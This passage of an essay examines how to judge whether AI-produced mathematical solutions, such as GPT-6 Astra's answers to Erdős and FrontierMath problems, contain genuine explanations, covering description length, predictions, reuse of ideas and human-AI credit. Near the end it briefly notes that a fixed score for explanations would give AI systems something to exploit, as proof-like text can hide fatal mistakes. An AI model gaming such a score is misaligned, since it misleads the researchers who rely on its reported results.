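For one of the two solutions that did count, the formal statement leaves out part of what the argument shows. The problem is about colouring infinite networks, and the Lean proof shows only that some slowly growing function has a certain property. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the argument seems to work for a specific function, about log n / log log n. This extra information doesn't change the score, and someone had to read the argument to find it.

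People have since solved more of the problems, often with AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom had written that mathematicians hadn't yet properly "digested" GPT-6 Astra's first five solutions.

### Measuring signs of an explanation

An explanation of a construction could be scored by how short a description it gives. In the Endless Exam, GPT-6 Astra described a set of 177,147 strings with an 11-by-64 table of numbers. A program can check the set from this table without listing the strings. But shorter descriptions aren't always easier to understand, as the three-line bin-packing program showed. A short description of a set also doesn't necessarily explain why no larger set was found.

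Successful predictions are stronger evidence of understanding, especially when a person makes them from an explanation. For example, the FunSearch team correctly guessed that large symmetric admissible sets exist in other dimensions. This supports their insight more than running the same program at a new size would, because a program can work at new sizes for reasons nobody knows, as the isosceles-triangle programs did. Still, a person can predict correctly by noticing a pattern without knowing its cause, as the FunSearch team did.

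A new theorem that reuses the idea is even better evidence, but it can take a long time to appear. The first AI solution in FrontierMath: Open Problems settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to publish the solution, possibly with further work inspired by the AI's ideas. Nobody could have scored that further work at the time of the test. People can also reuse an idea without understanding it, as Meng and Yang's work with the Jacobian counterexample showed.

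Another approach is to choose problems that seem to need a new idea, so that finding the object is a sign that the solver had one. Epoch AI chose a problem about a polynomial of degree 23 with prescribed symmetries partly because even large, highly optimised searches hadn't found such a polynomial. But it warned that an AI company could solve a problem by running a good search algorithm on a supercomputer for a month.

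Even when a solution contains new ideas, it can be hard to tell whether they came from the people or the AI. A team working with AI found the polynomial in 2026, and one of its members said the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear. Epoch AI at first listed the problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that an AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve on its own.

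### Can anyone score an explanation?

The Möbius example shows why this is hard. Testing the network only on odd numbers would reveal the problem, because it would never answer 0 and would be right about 41% of the time, no better than a program that always answers 1. But someone would only think of this test if they knew that squares other than 4 matter. With a new construction, there may be nobody who knows which cases would distinguish a general rule from a trick.

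Recognising an idea also takes expert judgement. GPT-6 Astra solved the network-colouring problem six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom thought at first glance that the solutions contained three different arguments. They call such comparisons subtle and subjective. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that only later analysis of a solution can show whether it needed new theory or just known techniques.

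According to Hongmin Li's *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), researchers can use a passed check to claim that a program or proof satisfies the stated conditions, but not to claim that they have explained the mechanism.

A fixed score for explanations would also give AI systems something to exploit. Boldt points out that developers train language models to produce text that resembles proofs, and that such text can contain fatal mistakes. The same could happen with explanations, and it might be harder to detect because no tool can check whether a reason is illuminating the way Lean checks a proof.

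One reply is that exams already test understanding. Researchers could give one group of mathematicians a construction and another group the same construction with an explanation, then ask both to predict what happens in an unfamiliar case or adapt the construction to a related problem. If the second group did better, the explanation helped. The definition of interpretability that Herrmann and Pallez used suits such a test because it requires a user to predict a method's results. As with any exam, the result would depend on who took part and which questions they had to answer.

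This would be slow and expensive, so it is unlikely to replace automatic scores. Boldt proposes a simpler rule for publishing results that would require people who report AI-generated mathematics to supply both a formal proof and an explanation written by a person. He notes that several First Proof referees said AI solutions often explained routine steps at length and rushed through the new and interesting ones. A formal proof doesn't correct that imbalance, because the computer checks every step in the same way.

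Automatic scores are more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. If an explanation implies that a construction works for every prime, a single prime where it fails shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.
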